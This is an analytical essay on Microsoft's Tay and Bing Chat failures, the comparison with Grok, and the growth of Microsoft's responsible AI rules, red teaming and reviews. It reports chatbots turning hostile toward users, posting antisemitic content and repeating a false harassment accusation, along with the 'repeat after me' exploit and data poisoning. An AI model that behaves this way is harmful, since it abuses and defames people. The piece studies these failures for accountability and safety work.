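Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. He conceded that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors, and that it is unclear where to draw the line. But he told O'Brien that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT, which had been on the market for two months, used similar technology and was much less likely to insult anyone. He found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails, though Microsoft may never have had them.

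Bird's remark is true of almost any product with millions of users, because no test team can reproduce everything those users will do, but it works less well as a defence of this release. Roose's two-hour conversation may have been hard to predict. However, a tester could have found the hostility that O'Brien found by asking Bing a few awkward questions about its mistakes.

### Why Bing Chat stayed online

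Microsoft kept Bing Chat online and restricted it, whereas it had withdrawn Tay. On 17 February, ten days after launch, it limited each session to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. In Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the Bing team said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Bing also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Microsoft had also blocked topics in Zo, though broader ones.

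Brad Smith, by then Microsoft's vice chair as well as its president, told Lesley Stahl in CBS News' *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that the company had fixed the problem in 24 hours. Stahl, who had tried the bot before and after the fix, said it was no longer fun. Smith answered that a company should slow down when it meets a problem, add safety features and then speed up again. Microsoft did roughly this, soon raising the limit to six turns (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and allowing 30 turns a session by 1 June (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

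For each Bing Chat reply, Microsoft fed the language model the user's latest message, the recent conversation, a set of standing instructions called the metaprompt, and the top search results. A strange or hostile exchange therefore became part of the input for the next answer, and the strangeness or hostility could build up over many turns. The cap could limit this buildup because a new session cleared the conversation.

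Bing Chat did not fail by learning from users' posts, the usual explanation for Tay's failure. Nothing that Roose typed changed the model for anyone else. Microsoft's engineers used people's conversations to improve the system, but they chose what to change. Users could still influence Bing Chat's replies indirectly, because its web search could retrieve pages they had published about it. A page affected a reply only when the search retrieved it, and it did not retrain the model.

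A limit on conversation length would have done little for Tay, which could post something offensive after only a message or two, whether or not a user had dictated it. Tay was also an experiment that only chatted, while Bing Chat answered searches and was part of Microsoft's race with Google. Users gave a thumbs-up to 71% of the Bing Chat answers they rated. Microsoft kept Bing Chat online because its fault was more manageable and probably also because the company had much more to lose commercially by withdrawing it.

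By the critics' standard, the waiting list was an improvement on Tay's launch. People who used Sydney had signed up to try an unfinished product, while many of the people Tay insulted had not agreed to take part. But a waiting list cannot protect people who never use the bot. In spring 2023, ChatGPT generated a false accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley. CTech reported that Bing repeated the accusation and cited as its source the column in which Turley had objected to it.

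The Bing Chat preview was also limited only in comparison with a search engine's usual reach. It reached 169 countries in its first week, and Mehdi's million tester previews came within a month, far more than the number of followers Tay gained before its first shutdown. Cheng's "more private way" describes Zo's first weeks on Kik better than it describes the Bing Chat preview. In May, Microsoft (2023) credited real-world testing with much of Bing's success and defended "learning in the open", which was close to what Lee had argued after Tay.

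### The comparison with Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, and many people compared it with Tay. Laptop Mag's *Think Grok is bad?* had already made the comparison after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to its instructions. The magazine thought Grok would not end up like Tay because its instructions kept it under control, but in July those instructions were part of the problem. xAI said that a code update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours, and that the faulty instructions had included one to reflect the tone of the posts it answered. Like Lee, xAI apologised and mentioned abuse by users. But Lee had blamed an attack and never said what the vulnerability was,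 while xAI traced the failure to its own update and quoted the instructions it held responsible.

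## What Tay changed in Microsoft's rules for AI

Microsoft's leaders later said Tay's failure had changed how the company builds AI. Some outsiders went further and credited Tay with starting Microsoft's responsible AI programme, the principles, committees and reviews that govern its AI products. Most of that programme did come after March 2016, but it is harder to show that Microsoft would have built something different without Tay.

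### Later claims about Tay's influence

Nadella gave his most detailed account in September 2016, when he told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons from Tay was to build AI that can resist a "corpus attack", his term for data poisoning. He said Microsoft was also asking what quality assurance means for such a system, and whether to launch it on a different body of language first "and watch". Such a launch would be close to the controlled trial that Miller and colleagues proposed a year later. Nadella was also a little defensive, calling Tay a research project, not a product, and complaining that the media no longer distinguished between the two.

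Nadella said in London in 2017, at the launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, that the Tay episode had "really influenced our design principles", Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said Microsoft had to be able to foresee attacks like the one on Tay, and was working on how to test AI and keep it under control.

Diana Kelley, a senior cybersecurity executive at Microsoft, said in July 2019 that learning from Tay had been "a really important part" of expanding a team's knowledge. She did not claim that Tay changed the company's rules. In 2023 Sarah Bird told CTech that Tay was "a very important learning experience in the company". The reporter, not Bird, added that Microsoft set up its responsible AI department as a result of Tay.

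The strongest claim about Tay's effect on Microsoft's rules comes from outside the company. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), which summarises a case study written with Santa Clara University, describes Tay as a crisis that Microsoft's employees saw as a chance to grow, and reports that their effort led to the company's 2018 AI principles. The article offers no evidence that the effort led to the principles. Microsoft's leaders had said only that they learned from Tay and that it influenced their principles, which could be true even if the company would have written principles anyway.

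### The Slate essay and the Aether Committee

Nadella first set out rules for AI in "The Partnership of the Future", an essay that Slate published on 28 June 2016, three months after Tay. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes the essay as the origin of Microsoft's current policies. Coppock's *Satya Nadella* reproduces its six rules: AI must assist humanity, be transparent, be efficient without destroying people's dignity, protect privacy, guard against bias, and have "algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm".

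The accountability rule, which also says designers should plan for the unexpected, is the most relevant to Tay. Nadella also wrote that technology must be "inclusive and respectful to everyone", according to MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence*. He had used almost the same words at Build when he said that Tay fell short. But he offered the rules in his essay for debate, and they were not binding. When Quartz asked in September what had become concrete, Nadella talked about making developers conscious of the principles and said he did not want to keep a scorecard.

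The Aether Committee (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) gave Microsoft's senior leaders a standing source of advice. According to the history on Eric Horvitz's website, Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded the committee with Brad Smith in 2016, and its first year of work was 2017. This explains why ITPro and one Microsoft article date it to 2017, while Microsoft's 2020 document *Our approach to responsible AI* gives 2016.

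Aether could not make binding policy, but its advice had some effect. In 2017 one of its working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which would need a special review before release. According to Horvitz's website, these reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customers' projects and limit others.

Aether also helped to develop the six principles that Microsoft published in January 2018 with *The Future Computed*, a book on AI and society: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Tay most plainly broke the principle of reliability and safety. The list that Nadella wrote soon after the failure had no separate rule on reliability or safety, which is odd if Tay was the main inspiration for Microsoft's principles.

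### From advice to binding rules

In November 2018 Microsoft published ten voluntary guidelines for people who build chatbots. In *Microsoft introduces guidelines for developing responsible conversational AI*, Cheng (2018) called them "a work in progress" and asked developers to use their own judgement. Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* describes how the company's marketing team applied them to a bot that emailed potential customers. The team wrote down what the bot was for, planned for unusual cases and had the bot flag a conversation for a person when it could not work out what the customer wanted. These steps are sensible for a sales assistant, but they would be harder to apply to Tay, which had no task beyond chatting and so no obvious point at which to involve a person.

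The Office of Responsible AI turned advice into rules. ITPro dates the Office's founding to 2018, but Horvitz's website gives 2019, and Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office, started in July 2019. Microsoft's 2020 document lists the Office's four functions: setting company-wide rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive uses and working on public policy. The Office took over the sensitive-use reviews from Aether, which went back to advising on new problems.

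The Office wrote the Responsible AI Standard with Aether's experts. Microsoft produced the first version in 2019 and was still piloting it in 2020, according to ITPro. Bird told CTech that this version was "not very actionable", because it required teams to make a system fair but had no instructions for doing so. Microsoft revised the Standard in 2022.

Bird used fairness to show how the Standard now breaks a principle into goals. A system should work equally well for different groups, allocate things such as credit fairly even if its data reflects existing inequalities, and avoid stereotyping or demeaning people in what it writes. Tay would have failed the last goal within hours. Judging by Bird's account, Microsoft took about six years to turn the lesson that its systems shouldn't insult people into a goal its engineers could test.

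Microsoft also has an AI Red Team, which attacks new and high-impact systems by hand and with software tools. This is the part of the programme closest to what Nadella said he had learned from Tay. The team now studies memory poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates a system into remembering false information. Nadella expressed an earlier version of this concern when he spoke of a "corpus attack".

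### Whether Tay was the cause

Microsoft mostly leaves Tay out when it tells the history of these bodies. Neither the 2020 document nor the account of Aether on Horvitz's website mentions it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) begins its account of how the principles and the Standard developed with the company's commitment to human rights, and that account does not mention Tay either. Even when it announced its chatbot guidelines in 2018, Microsoft credited lessons from Comic Chat, a graphical chat service from 1995, and from Cortana and Zo, but not Tay.

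One exception is Microsoft's current training course for business leaders, *Prepare for responsible AI*, which describes Tay as "an early lesson" that "reinforced the need to anticipate misuse and design safeguards from day one". "Reinforced" is a more modest claim than the World Economic Forum's, and probably more accurate.

The omissions are weak evidence against Tay's influence, since few companies would start an official history with their most embarrassing product. The leaders' statements are not much stronger evidence for it, because a story of failure leading to reform makes the company look good and gives executives something constructive to say when journalists bring up Tay. Nadella's interview with Quartz deserves more weight than the later remarks because he described specific technical lessons within six months, before Microsoft had an Office of Responsible AI or a Standard to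 explain.

Some of Microsoft's work on AI and society may be older than Tay. CTech dates the company's FATE research group, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI, to 2016 but gives no month, so the group could have started before or after Tay's launch. The interest behind it almost certainly predates Tay. By June 2016, three months after Tay failed, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, was co-chairing a White House symposium on AI and society and had written in the New York Times about AI's "White Guy Problem", according to 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard against bias'*. She is unlikely to have taken up the subject because of Tay.

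Nadella's essay was also part of a wider argument about AI. *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI* (Boyle, 2016) placed it in the context of a series of White House workshops on AI and a debate about whether the technology could threaten humanity. The day after the essay appeared, an interviewer at the Aspen Ideas Festival asked Nadella whether AI would eliminate jobs. He answered that the real need was for "guidelines for the creators of AI", as Huddleston and Murray (2016) reported in *CEO Daily*. He was offering guidelines in response to several worries, including badly behaved chatbots.

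Facial recognition probably did more than Tay to shape the reviews. Microsoft's 2020 document gives it as an example of the sensitive uses on which Aether advised. When Bird explained the Standard's goal of equal accuracy, she cited Gender Shades, a study that found face-analysis software less accurate for some groups than for others. The criteria for a sensitive use also fit facial recognition better than they fit Tay, since they cover systems that could affect someone's legal status or access to credit, work or housing, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights.

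According to the World Economic Forum, Microsoft copied the programme's structure, a central group with representatives across the company, from its existing work on privacy, security and accessibility. Tay therefore most plausibly influenced the parts of the programme that deal with deliberate misuse and testing, the subjects Nadella raised in 2016. It is much less likely to be the reason Microsoft has rules on fairness or human rights, or a department to enforce them.

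### The programme in 2026

In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), Crampton, who heads the Office, wrote that she reports to Brad Smith, one of the company's top executives. Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, co-chair a Responsible AI Council, where executives from across the business meet quarterly. Staff known as responsible AI champions help product teams apply the rules.

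Although the programme has grown, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, around the time of Bing Chat's release. Some former members felt betrayed and worried about the company's direction, according to WinBuzzer (2023). Microsoft replied that it still had other teams working on responsible AI, and both Aether and the Office survived.

Microsoft rewrote the Standard again in the year to June 2026. The new version separates the company's duties when it develops AI from its duties when it deploys other companies' AI. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only to particular cases, such as AI agents that act on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the company can update the case-specific requirements as risks change.

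In the same year, according to the transparency report, the Office handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases, almost a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and its red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. At this volume, the reviews are routine, which they were not in 2016. But these counts don't measure how many products Microsoft changed or dropped because of the reviews.

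### How Tay would fare in today's review

The transparency report describes the current process in enough detail to imagine Tay going through it. Tay's makers would probably have to take part even if they called it a research project, as Nadella did. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, the Office also assesses the company's internal AI projects.

The team would begin by answering a few factual questions, and software would use the answers to decide which requirements applied. Tay held open-ended conversations and Microsoft had planned for it to remember its users, so it would fall under the new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires teams to prevent a system from behaving too much like a person and to stop users from becoming emotionally entangled with it. Tay posed as a 19-year-old with a favourite Pokémon, so it would immediately have trouble meeting these requirements. Reviewers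 might therefore stop or redesign Tay for a reason unrelated to its posts about Hitler, but a blander bot with the same "repeat after me" function would be just as easy to abuse.

It is less certain that the sensitive-use review would have helped. Tay made no decisions about anyone's credit or legal status, but reviewers could have argued that it might cause psychological injury or violate people's dignity, which the criteria list as a human right. However, a project qualifies only if its makers or the Office can foresee such harm from its use or misuse. Tay's team believed it had dealt with abuse, so it might have seen no reason to submit the project.

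Microsoft also requires teams to identify what a system can do and how an attacker might exploit it. This exercise should have revealed "repeat after me" if it was a built-in function, but the behaviour would not have been on any list of features if Tay had picked it up from its training data.

Red teaming would have been the best chance of catching the flaw. Twitter users found the phrase within hours. Unlike the testers in Lee's stress tests, red teamers would have had the job of making Tay say something vile, and they would very likely have tried getting it to repeat them. Microsoft's automated tests, which send a system many prompts and score its answers, might also have found replies like the one about the Holocaust. Software that checks a bot's output for hateful content could then have blocked both the abuse users dictated and the abuse Tay produced itself, though it would have missed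 some.

Bing Chat misbehaved despite the revised Responsible AI Standard and months of red teaming, so it is unclear how much these measures prevent failures. Even when testers find a fault, managers may decide to accept it.

Tests before release would help least against data poisoning, because a bot that learns from the public can pass them all and then change after launch. If Tay did learn from its attackers, only monitoring after launch could have caught the change. Microsoft now has written plans for 13 kinds of AI incident. With such a plan, the company might have taken Tay offline well before the sixteenth hour, though some of the tweets would already have been public.
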